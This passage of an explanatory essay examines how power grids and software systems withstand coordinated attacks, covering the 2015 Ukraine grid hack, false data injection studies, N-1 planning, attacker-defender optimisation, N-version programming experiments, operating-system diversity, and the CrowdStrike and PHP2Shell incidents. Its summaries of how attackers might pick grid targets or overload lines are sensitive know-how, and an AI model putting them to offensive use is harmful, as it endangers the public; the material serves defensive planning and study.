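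Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting chair in 2014, condemned the newspaper for publishing sensitive information. The study remains secret, so independent engineers can't check how it modeled automatic protection or operators' actions, which strongly affect how far a failure spreads. The study is a reason to take coordinated attacks seriously, but the number nine is much less certain than its fame suggests.

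### Ukraine: a shared control system and a manual backup

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and switched off about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power.

The substations were spread over several regions and run by three separate companies. That distance would have protected them well against saboteurs on the ground, but each company controlled many substations from a central system, so hackers who controlled that system did not have to travel to any of them. They hit all three companies within about half an hour. Spare lines were of little use because the same system could disconnect them too. The hackers also interfered with the backup power at some control centres, leaving the operators there without electricity.

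Crews then drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. All customers had electricity again within about six hours, although the distributors had to run parts of their grids manually for months while they repaired their computers. Manual switching worked as a backup because it did not depend on the hacked software. A utility that has removed its manual switches, or no longer employs enough people to operate them, would not have this option.

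The hackers cut off far more customers than the Berlin arsonists did, but for much less time. Even if all 225,000 had waited the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. The 20,000 Berlin households that waited until 7 January lost about 2 million customer-hours by themselves. The Ukrainian lines and transformers were intact and only needed switching on, whereas the Berlin cables had melted.

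### Simulated attacks with false data

Hackers can also try to mislead a grid's operators without touching the switches. A control room estimates the flow on every line from thousands of measurements, and a computer uses those estimates to calculate how much each power station should generate. False measurements could cause the computer to send too much power down a line that is already near its limit.

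Earlier simulations had suggested that false data injection attacks would work. Chu, Zhang and colleagues, in *N − 1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, found that those simulations had used too simple a model of the control room. The model's computer only had to keep each line within its limit under current conditions, whereas on an N-1 grid it must also leave room for the power that would shift onto the line if another failed.

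In the town with two 100 MW lines, the operator follows the N-1 criterion and limits the load to 100 MW, so each line carries 50 MW. Suppose false data hide another 12 MW of demand. The real load is then 112 MW, and each line carries 56 MW, still far below its limit. The deception does damage only if one line fails, because the other must then carry all 112 MW, 12% more than its rating.

Chu and colleagues found much the same on a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 nodes. Their first attack, designed with the simple model, targeted the most heavily loaded transformer, which was at 77% of its limit. The attacker's calculations predicted an overload, but the actual flow did not change.

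They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the operator's programs and targeted the 25 cases in which a line or transformer would come close to its limit if another failed. The attacks could cause an overload in eight of these cases. Most of the overloads were below 10%, and all of them required a particular line or transformer to fail first. When nothing had failed, the researchers could not overload any of the five most heavily loaded elements, even when they let the attacker falsify local demand by as much as 90%.

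The successful attacks also took extensive resources. One involved false measurements from more than 800 nodes, about 40% of the grid. Overloaded lines take time to heat up, so operators might fix the problem before anything shut down. Chu and colleagues add that an attacker who can make a line fail could cut several lines and would not need false data.

In *Revealing Vulnerability of N-1 Secure Power Systems to Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who physically disables part of the grid and uses a cyberattack to worsen the resulting overload. On standard test grids with 14, 57 and 118 nodes, such an attack could cause a second loss and even start a cascade, although the grids met the N-1 criterion.

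The two results are compatible because the physical attack uses up the spare capacity that the N-1 criterion provides, and false data can then lead to an overload. In the town example, cutting one line leaves the other with exactly enough capacity for the load the operator believes is there, and the hidden 12 MW overloads it.

The main disagreement is whether such an attack is worth the effort. Chu and colleagues think an attacker capable of physical sabotage has simpler options. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that false data could let a saboteur do more damage with fewer physical attacks, which would matter to a small group. However, their grids were far smaller than the simulated Texas one, and falsifying enough measurements may be much easier in a grid of 118 nodes than in one of 2,000.

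Neither study covers what happened in Ukraine, where the hackers opened the switches themselves. Enough spare capacity to survive the loss of one component offers little protection if the attacker controls the system that can disconnect dozens.

### Regional outages and national blackouts

Martin Braun, the Fraunhofer institute director, told The Insider after the September attacks that saboteurs could plausibly cause long outages in a region, but a long national blackout would be considerably harder to cause. Several failures would have to coincide, and protection systems, operators and the rest of the grid would all have to fail to contain them.

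The German attacks of 2026 fit this distinction. In Berlin, two substations lost their supply, and the outage stayed within the south-west of the city. The Rhineland attack removed far more megawatts, but the European grid could replace them. Local customers depend on the few cables that reach their neighbourhood, whereas a large power station is one of hundreds that can supply the same grid. Rehtanz notes that the European grid has split into parts several times, and that the parts kept running with only minor interruptions.

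We can infer less from this evidence about a stronger attacker. The September suspect apparently worked alone, and the Berlin arsonists hit a single bridge. Neither case involved well-prepared teams attacking several important sites at once, the situation that Gandi, Saurugg and Braun himself consider dangerous.

Blackouts can also spread across a country without massive destruction. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 without an attack on the grid, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning because the equipment was largely undamaged. The Berlin outage was local but lasted longer. Braun's claim is strongest for blackouts that are both national and long, since these require a widespread failure and damage that is slow to repair.

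The size of the grid also matters. In *Ireland could face ‘total blackout’ after coordinated power grid sabotage, expert warns* (O’Keeffe, 2026), an engineer says that simultaneous attacks on the Irish grid's major assets could overwhelm its safety margins. Ireland has far fewer power stations to make up for lost output, and only undersea cables link it to its neighbours. The 4,200 MW lost in the Rhineland is around 1% of peak demand on the continental grid but more than half of peak demand on the island of Ireland. Braun and the more pessimistic Irish engineer could therefore both be right.

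Braun says that whether the German grid would collapse depends on which components fail, whether they fail together and how the grid is operating at the time, not on a fixed number of lost megawatts or substations. FERC's claim is consistent with this, because it specifies particular substations on a hot summer day. But quoting the number nine without those conditions makes it sound like a fixed threshold.

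A much stronger adversary, with the weapons of a major military power, can black out most of a country. On 23 November 2022, Russia fired about 70 missiles at Ukraine's energy infrastructure. All the nuclear power stations disconnected from the grid, and most customers lost power. But the nuclear stations were back on the grid within a few days.

Braun considers repair speed as important as the size of the initial damage. Damage to equipment that crews can bypass or fix quickly is a much smaller problem than damage to a major component that takes a long time to replace, or one that the operator needs to restart the grid. He recommends spare equipment, secure communications and regular practice in restoring power. Saurugg adds that preparing the public for outages may also deter attackers, who have less reason to strike if people can cope.

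## Whether to plan for the worst attack, and what to spend on

The attacks that most worry grid engineers disable several components at once, but the N-1 criterion only requires a grid to survive the loss of one. A stricter rule, such as N-2 or N-3, would require it to survive the loss of any two or three. Planners would then have to test far more combinations and build far more lines.

### Why N-1 can't simply become N-3

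Bienstock, Harnett and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Controlling Risky Contingencies of Transmission Systems*, count the possible combinations in a grid with 10,000 components. The last column assumes a computer that tests 1,000 of them per second:

| Components lost together | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Two | 49,995,000 | 14 hours |
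| Three | 166,616,670,000 | 5 years |
| Four | 416,416,712,497,500 | 13,000 years |

Many computers working in parallel could test the loss of every pair of components, and even every triple. But at this stage each further loss multiplies the number of combinations by thousands, so testing every possible attack on nine or ten components is infeasible.

Building a grid that can withstand several losses would be harder than testing whether it can. If each line is rated at 100 MW, a town that draws 200 MW needs two lines with no spare, three to withstand the loss of any one (N-1), four for any two (N-2) and five for any three (N-3). In *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), the National Research Council warned that a rule covering multiple losses would probably be expensive, and might reduce how much power the grid could transfer until companies built more lines. It thought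 some movement toward such a rule was justified, but wanted a careful study of costs and benefits before anyone went beyond N-2. Even N-3 would cover far fewer losses than a major storm can cause. Bienstock and colleagues report that 142 components were out at once during Hurricane Sandy.

Adding a line can also reduce the power a grid can deliver. Suppose two identical 100 MW lines supply a town, and the owner adds a third with the same electrical properties but a rating of only 50 MW. Power divides equally among the three, so the new line reaches its limit when the total is 150 MW. The town could draw 200 MW before the third line was added, and can do so again only if the operator switches that line off.

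However, N-1 is stricter than its name suggests. Planners often simulate the loss of one component at peak demand, with a rare and severe type of short circuit at a critical point. The National Research Council notes that this can be harder on the grid than losing several components at a quieter time. So a grid that passes the test may survive larger attacks on a mild night, as California's did in the Metcalf attack.

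### Searching for the worst attack

Planners can find the most damaging combination without testing all of them. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, treat an attack as a game with three moves:

1. The planner chooses which components to protect.
2. The attacker, who knows the defences, disables up to k of the other components.
3. The operator runs what is left as cheaply as possible, with a penalty for any demand that goes unmet.

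The attacker predicts the operator's response and picks the losses that make even the best response as costly as possible. The planner predicts both moves and picks the defences that keep this cost as low as possible. The problem is therefore to find

min (over defences) max (over attacks) min (over operating plans) of the cost

A computer can rule out most of the attacks without simulating them. Suppose an oil pipeline operator's current plan sends 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000 barrels a day through four pipelines. If an attacker cuts the first two, the operator can leave everything else unchanged and lose at most 30,000 barrels a day. If the computer has already found a pair whose loss cuts deliveries by 50,000 barrels, it can discard every pair that carries less than that. It then simulates a promising attack from the rest. The operator's best response to that attack is a new plan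 with different flows, which the computer can use to discard more attacks.

To choose the defences, the computer starts with any plan, finds the worst attack against it and puts that attack on a list. It then finds the plan that does best against every attack on the list, and adds the worst attack against that new plan. It repeats these steps until the latest attack does no more damage to the current plan than the attacks already on the list.

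Brown and colleagues tried this on a standard test grid with 48 nodes and 69 lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the planner could protect eight, so there were hundreds of thousands of possible attacks and billions of possible defences. Without protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduced this to $421,028, although it protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack. The attacker's best reply was to leave the other two alone and cut four different lines. The natural rule is to protect all four lines from the original attack first. A planner who did so, and then chose the other four as well as possible, would have faced a cost of $538,192 an hour, 28% more than under the best defence.

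Ranked lists of important sites can mislead for a similar reason. A city with one bomb-disposal truck should station it in the centre, but a city with two should put them in two other places. The best pair of sites may not include the best single site, so a planner can't always get a good defence by picking sites from the top of a list.

Protecting a few shared parts can also make existing spares useful. Brown and colleagues modelled part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. In the Louisiana section, an attacker could stop all output by destroying the two storage sites, however many pipelines led away from them. When a small backbone of components was protected, the attacker had to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half.

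Adding a few spare routes to a network that has none may cost little. Companies that trim their supply chains to the lowest cost tend to end up with only one route to each place. If nine links connect ten warehouses in a chain, cutting any link splits the network. A tenth link joining the two ends makes a ring, which stays connected after any single cut but not after two.

### How far to trust the worst case

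The model of the test grid uses simplified, linear equations for power flow. Grid operators use similar equations every day, but these equations leave out voltage problems like those behind the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Bienstock and colleagues use the full equations and model an adversary with a fixed budget who makes it harder for power to flow through lines. On a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, the adversary did most of the damage to voltage through only four lines. But their method improves an attack step by step, so it can settle on a very damaging attack without finding the worst one.

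The size of real grids is another difficulty. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could find the worst attack on a full-scale grid but not the best defence against it. *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) improved the search for attacks, and researchers have kept working on faster methods for the three-move problem.

Assuming that attackers understand the system perfectly is deliberately cautious, since an attacker who knows less can't do more damage. It may also be fairly realistic. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers plan attacks using only public sources, which often contained everything they needed. But the assumption leaves out the benefit of secrecy. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, visible patrols and sensors raised the chance of detecting an intruder from 4% to 11%. One hidden sensor field and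 two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%, although intruders would eventually learn about them.

The planner also has to choose k, the number of targets the attacker can hit. Brown and colleagues suggest trying a range of values, and question whether terrorists could strike more than ten substations in a region simultaneously. Ten is a sensible limit for teams with explosives, who need people at every site. It is too low for hackers like those in Ukraine, who could reach dozens of substations through one control system. A model that limits the attacker to ten separate targets wouldn't cover such an attack unless the planner entered the control system as a single target.

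### Dividing a budget between two sites

Planning for the worst attack can leave less money for protecting against accidents. Golany and colleagues concluded that a defender with a limited budget should spend it on the sites where it does the most good if the threat is accidents, but should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an intelligent attacker.

Suppose a company has $10 million to protect two sites. A disaster would cost $100 million at site A and $80 million at site B. Each million dollars of protection reduces the damage by $4 million at A and by $6 million at B. An accident is equally likely at either site, while an attacker strikes wherever the damage would be greater:

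| Spending | Damage at A | Damage at B | Average accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| In proportion to possible damage | $78 million | $53 million | $66 million | $78 million |
| $8 million on A, $2 million on B | $68 million | $68 million | $68 million | $68 million |

The company should spend everything on B if it is protecting against accidents, because each dollar does more there. If it faces an attacker, it should spend on A until an attack would do the same damage at either site. Golany and colleagues found that dividing protection in proportion to what is at stake, as many organisations do, was not the best policy for either danger.

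If the company expects one disaster but doesn't know whether it will be an accident or an attack, moving money from B to A is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 20%. Each million moved adds $1 million to the average damage from an accident but takes $4 million off the damage from an attack. The company doesn't need to estimate the chance precisely, as long as it can tell whether it is above 20%.

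### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts disagree about whether anyone can supply such a number. Many estimate the risk of terrorism by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this kind of probabilistic risk analysis in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, after an expert committee criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for using it for bioterrorism.

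They argue that a probability expresses a degree of belief based on current knowledge, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist attack. Analysts should start from existing defences and what they know about the attackers, then reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change. Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, had meant a 65% chance, but State Department officials thought it meant a much lower one. When Kent asked the others who had worked on it what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

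Brown and Cox reply that past attacks can point a defender in the wrong direction. In one of their invented examples, the defender knows only the totals in the last row:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

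Type A looks four times as likely to succeed in the totals, but only because elite attackers have usually chosen it. Type B is easier for both groups. If the defender strengthens defences against type A, elite attackers may switch to type B, which almost always works for them.

Brown and Cox also doubt that experts can predict an attacker's choice, citing research by Philip Tetlock in which expert forecasts of political behaviour did slightly worse than random guesses. Their alternative is to choose a defence that works tolerably well whatever the attacker may know. They return to the attacker who has a stronger plan with a 60% chance of working and a weaker plan with a 30% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the toll to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Their figures give these average numbers of deaths:

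| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend only against the stronger plan | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the stronger plan will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work, preferring the weaker if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes the attacker will choose the stronger plan will defend only against that plan. This is the right choice if the attacker can't learn more, but if the attacker can investigate both plans, it could lead to more than twice as many deaths as splitting the defence. Splitting the defence limits the expected death toll to 144,000 in all three cases.

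These calculations also use probabilities, so the example doesn't show that probability is useless against attackers. An analyst who modelled the attacker's research correctly would reach the same answer, and Brown and Cox accept that this can be done. Their criticism applies more strongly to asking experts for one attack probability and treating it as fixed. Ezell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reassessing after every change, but they concede that it is nearly impossible to know whether attackers have noticed a new defence.

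Worst-case planning doesn't remove the need for probabilities. It can show where $10 million will do most to limit the damage from an attack, but not whether to spend $10 million or $100 million, or whether the money would save more lives in hospitals. For those decisions, even a rough estimate of how likely an attack is will be better than none.

### What US rules require in 2026

US rules cover multiple losses and the protection of key substations separately. The National Research Council complained in 2012 that planning standards had given "little consideration" to terrorists destroying several facilities. The current planning standard still doesn't require the grid to be able to survive such an attack.

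Operators can create some temporary spare capacity without building anything. During storms and forest fires, they may reduce power transfers and postpone maintenance. The council recommended doing the same when the threat of terrorism is high, though this helps only if there is a warning.

A separate standard, CIP-014, covers physical security. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025) explains that owners must identify substations whose loss could make the grid unstable, split it uncontrollably or start a cascade. They must then assess the threats to those sites and prepare security plans. Mejia's *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element*, a May 2026 presentation for companies in Texas, still described the third version of the standard and listed physical security among the year's priorities for compliance monitoring.

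A fourth version of the standard is pending. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, traces it to a December 2022 FERC order and to a NERC review that found owners were assessing their substations inconsistently. NERC's board adopted the new version on 17 June 2026, and NERC applied for regulatory approval on 28 July.

A more consistent assessment should help, but the standard, as worded, appears to call for testing substations one at a time. Nine substations could all pass because losing any one of them would be harmless, even if losing all nine would be disastrous. Attacker-defender optimisation is designed to find such groups.

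Regulators have gone further in protecting small computer systems. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger cybersecurity rules for "low impact" systems, the lowest of the grid's three risk categories (FERC, 2026). A hacker who controls one such system may do little harm, but one who controls hundreds could do far more.

### Spending on repair

Owners can also spend on shortening outages. Large transformers are the main concern because they are hard to replace and few spares exist. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, parts of the southern grid took several months to restore, and the National Research Council warned that damage from an attack on large transformers could take much longer to repair.

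Suppose a country has 30 key substations that each depend on one large transformer. Installing a second transformer at every site would take 30 spares, and one bomb might destroy both transformers at a site. Five spares in distant warehouses could replace any five transformers that an attacker destroys. If only some sites had spares, the attacker could choose a substation without one, but warehouse spares can serve any of the 30. However, customers may have no power until a replacement is running, and the spares must suit the sites that need them.

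An owner who considers only accidents will buy too few spare transformers. If each of 30 transformers has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, more than two will fail in only about 1 year in 300, so two spares are almost always enough for accidents. Even with two spares, an attacker who can destroy six transformers would leave four sites waiting for new ones.

Quick repairs also leave less time for a second attack, even when the first causes no blackout. If attacks come at random, once every 100 days on average, the chance of another during a 27-day repair, as at Metcalf, is 24%, compared with 7% during a seven-day repair. Quick repairs don't have this advantage against simultaneous attacks.

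The National Academies, in *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), distinguish between making equipment harder to damage and making it easier to restore. The two sometimes conflict. A wall that keeps floodwater away from a transformer may also block the heavy machinery that crews need for repairs. But clearly separating a substation's functions makes it both harder to damage and easier to repair. The National Research Council suggests building new substations instead of enlarging old ones, and letting some lines bypass intermediate substations, so that less power depends on any one site.

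Someone has to pay for these measures before an attack. Brown and Cox argue that US terrorism insurance weakens infrastructure owners' incentive to do so, because the government's support protects them from losses they might otherwise try to prevent. Brown and colleagues suggest subsidies or tax changes, and note that spare transmission capacity may partly pay for itself by letting companies trade more power.

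Spare transformers are not enough if nobody knows what has failed. The National Academies stress that utilities need trained crews, supply chains, communications and ways to assess damage in place before an outage begins. A physical attack on transformers or a cyberattack on the control room may leave the other target working. An attacker who combines the two can force crews to find and replace damaged equipment without their usual computers. Utilities therefore need to practise restoring power with those computers switched off, using radios or other links that don't depend on the same network or on mains electricity.

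## Whether different components really fail separately

Both sides in the redundancy debate want spares to differ. A radio that doesn't use the utility's own network is valuable after a cyberattack because hackers have to defeat it separately. The two sides disagree about how much difference engineers can achieve and whether it is worth the cost.

### Three grades of diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of keeping redundant components from failing together.

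Designers who use **separation** isolate components from as many shared causes of failure as they can. They give machines separate power supplies and keep programming teams apart so that one team's misunderstanding doesn't spread to another. At best, the components will then fail independently, but they probably won't, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

With **forced diversity**, designers also require the components to differ, for instance by telling each team to use a different algorithm. The teams may then find different inputs difficult, so the covariance of the components' failures can fall to zero or below. However, designers have no clear way to predict how much they will gain.

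With **tailored diversity**, designers know the conditions in which each component tends to fail and pair it with one that works well in them. Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold. Unit A fails on 2% of hot days and never on cold ones, while unit B fails on 2% of cold days and never on hot ones. Each fails on 1% of days. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 day in 10,000, but these two never fail on the same day.

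If a broken unit stays broken, an attacker who controls the temperature can still defeat the pair by heating the room and then cooling it. Tailoring also requires a list of threats, and an adaptive attacker will look for one that isn't on it.

In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini found that most proposals for diversity in computer security relied on separation or forced diversity. The designers hoped that components with unknown flaws would not all fall to the same attack, but they did not discuss how to choose between diverse designs or measure the benefit. One project's designers stated that their system was not prone to common-mode failures because it supported several programming languages and platforms. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this described the designers' intention rather than what they had achieved.

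### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether different components fail separately. It examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the computer acts on the majority's answer. Supporters of the method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

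Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which had already been used before and had many of its ambiguities removed, and they were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

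Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six versions never failed, and all but four were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures were independent, we would expect about 127 such cases, which we get by multiplying the two failure rates in each of the 351 possible pairs and adding the results. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

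The published counts also show how well small groups of versions would have done. These figures are averages over every possible choice of versions:

| Failures per million inputs | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two versions fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 37 | 1 |

Each side can find support in this table. Three versions that voted would have failed 19 times less often than one version, but over 30 times more often than an engineer who assumed independence would have calculated. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011), mention a later reanalysis of the same data that emphasised the improvement over a single version.

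About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Each programmer had made the mistake alone, so keeping them apart could not have prevented it.

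An attacker who had found one of the two inputs that made eight versions fail would send it deliberately. If three versions are chosen at random, the chance that at least two of them fail is 20% on such an input, compared with 0.004% on a random input.

### The objections and the reply

The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length.

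Avizienis called the programming process "casual" and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. He and his colleague Michael Lyu also complained that the task was small, with a six-page specification compared with 64 pages in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, and three versions voting together failed on 20%. Knight and Leveson also argued that the longer UCLA specification left less room for diversity because it told programmers which algorithms to use.

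The UCLA researchers said they had found few identical faults in their own programs. Knight and Leveson considered this the wrong measure, because a voting system depends on whether programs fail at the same time. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This mistake made versions fail together on only eight inputs, while faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program, often caused failures on the same input.

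Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised the more useful objection that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors. If they make different errors, the computer can detect the disagreement and stop. Knight and Leveson answered that a program that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable.

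Which of them is right depends on whether stopping is safe. When the two programs that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg disagreed, the signals turned red, and trains can wait at a red signal. An attacker who wanted to stop the trains, however, would need only to make the programs disagree. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the Airbus A320 has several flight computers. Each runs two different programs and disconnects itself if they disagree, and another computer takes over. Four computers of two types, from different manufacturers, can control the aircraft's pitch, and the pilots also have a limited mechanical backup.

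The strongest reply to the complaints about method came from a NASA experiment. Its 20 programs came from four universities that used a process closely related to UCLA's, and Kelly, another of the critics, was on the team. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. On average, a single version failed on 60 inputs in 10,000 and three voting versions failed on 2, compared with about 1 or fewer if failures had been independent. This gap between the observed and expected rates was much smaller than in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the effect of shared mistakes seems to vary a good deal between projects.

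A small experiment can't measure that penalty when the required reliability is extreme. US regulators interpret "extremely improbable" for an airliner's critical systems as at most one failure in a billion hours. One computer would need about 114,000 years to run that long. Much less testing would be needed if failures were independent, because two programs that each failed once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But testing whether they were that independent would again take billions of hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

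Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, show that some contact between development teams can make a system more reliable than strict separation would. Suppose two isolated teams produce versions that each fail on 10 inputs in 10,000, and when one fails, the other also fails 10% of the time. Both then fail on 1 input in 10,000. If a manager answers both teams' questions about the specification, each version may fail on only 2 inputs in 10,000, but when one fails, the other may also fail 30% of the time. The versions are now more alike, but both fail on only 0.6 inputs in 10,000.

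### Vulnerabilities shared between operating systems

Wrong answers to radar data are only an indirect guide to security flaws. Counting the known flaws that affect more than one product is more direct. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues did this for 11 operating systems in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), using about 15 years of entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

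Systems from the same family, such as two versions of Windows, shared many flaws, but systems from different families shared few. More than half of the 55 possible pairs had at most one flaw in common when the researchers left out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker could exploit only from the machine itself. This is much less overlap than the results for student programs might suggest. One likely reason is that taking over a computer usually depends on details of its code, which differ more between products than the hard parts of a specification do.

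The counts cover only flaws that someone has found and reported, and a database entry may not list every affected product. *Lazarus* (2019), a later project by Garcia, Bessani and Neves on systems that tolerate intruders, therefore groups entries with similar descriptions, in case they record the same weakness under different names. Its software uses these groups to estimate which combination of operating systems is safest, and replaces a system when the risk of a shared flaw becomes too high. This is closer to tailored diversity than choosing different products once, but it can't respond to a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

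The same application can run on different operating systems. Powell and colleagues describe a laptop for aircraft maintenance that runs one application on several operating systems at once. A small program beneath them, called a hypervisor, compares their outputs before passing anything on. An attacker who takes over one operating system can't send false commands unless the outputs from the others match. But the operating systems all share the same hypervisor, hardware and application, and a flaw in any of these could defeat the whole arrangement.

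### CrowdStrike and PHP

Most organisations make no such effort and buy the same popular products. Security researchers call this a software monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop over a large area. Two recent events show how it can turn many separate computers into one target.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Its software expected 20 pieces of data, tried to read a 21st and crashed the whole machine. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

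The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. These organisations had different owners, buildings and power supplies. This separation didn't protect them, because the same company could change the software on all their machines at once. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected.

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, and the company helped its customers recover. An attacker who gained control of such an update system could choose a worse moment and offer no help. One defence is to send updates to a small group of computers first, as CrowdStrike promised after the outage. If spares receive each update a day later than the main machines, they can take over when an update turns out to be faulty.

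The second event showed the risk of waiting. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a warning from the security company Malwarebytes that an attacker could run malicious code on a server without logging in.

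Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. According to Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, many site owners took their services offline as a precaution, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. For some readers, the defence had the same immediate effect as a successful attack on a site's availability.

The expected wave of break-ins had not appeared by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. Yet attackers had been trying since 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), which says that mass activity began soon after the fixes were released. By 28 October, the monitoring company GreyNoise had recorded 209,276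 attempts from 414 internet addresses (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026), but only two had demonstrably succeeded, both against its own decoys.

More serious reports followed. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries, and had breached a network connected to the US government. The firewalls were an added layer of defence, and a flaw in them let the hackers in. The hackers appear to have used a flaw found almost everywhere to reach a few valuable targets, so the absence of mass exploitation is weak evidence that a monoculture is safe.

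It is harder to judge whether the shutdowns were necessary, and Irei was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. The fixes and closures may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit. The successful attacks on GreyNoise's decoys each took nine requests and about six megabytes of data. They worked by corrupting the server's memory, and such attacks often depend on exactly how a program is laid out there, which can differ between two servers running the same PHP code.

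Defenders can create such differences deliberately and with little effort. Littlewood and Strigini mention proposals to randomise how a computer translates a program into machine code, so that every copy does the same job with a different internal layout. An attack designed for one copy may only crash another. This doesn't help if the flaw is in the program's logic, because every copy has the same logic.

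One advantage of a monoculture is that one team can fix a flaw for everybody. The PHP developers released fixes for all their supported versions on the same day. If websites had used ten languages instead, each flaw would have endangered fewer websites, but ten teams would have had to find and fix their own flaws, some with far fewer people.

### What diversity costs

Writing N versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code. Measured costs have been lower, because the versions can share a specification and tests. Powell and colleagues cite one real system in which diversity added between 42% and 71% to development costs, and an estimate of 60% for another. Owners must then maintain every version for as long as they use it.

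Money spent on diversity could also be spent on other ways of making a system dependable. Boeing decided against diverse application software for the 777. According to Salako and Strigini, the argument was that isolating the teams would have hindered communication between developers and made the system less dependable. Knight and Leveson complained that almost no one had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing.

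People now use AI to write many versions of a program cheaply, but if they use the same model for all of them, the versions may share that model's mistakes. AI has also made attacks cheaper. In July 2026, a researcher found a way into WordPress, a popular program for running websites, by having an AI model examine its code. Pantheon's *The AI Exploitation Era* puts the cost at about $25 for ten hours of the model's time.

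With diverse components, an attacker must repeat this work for each product, but at that price searching four products would cost $100. The true cost is higher because it includes the researcher's skill and the searches that find nothing. Even so, diversity that relies on flaws being expensive to find gives less protection than it used to, unless defenders use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first.

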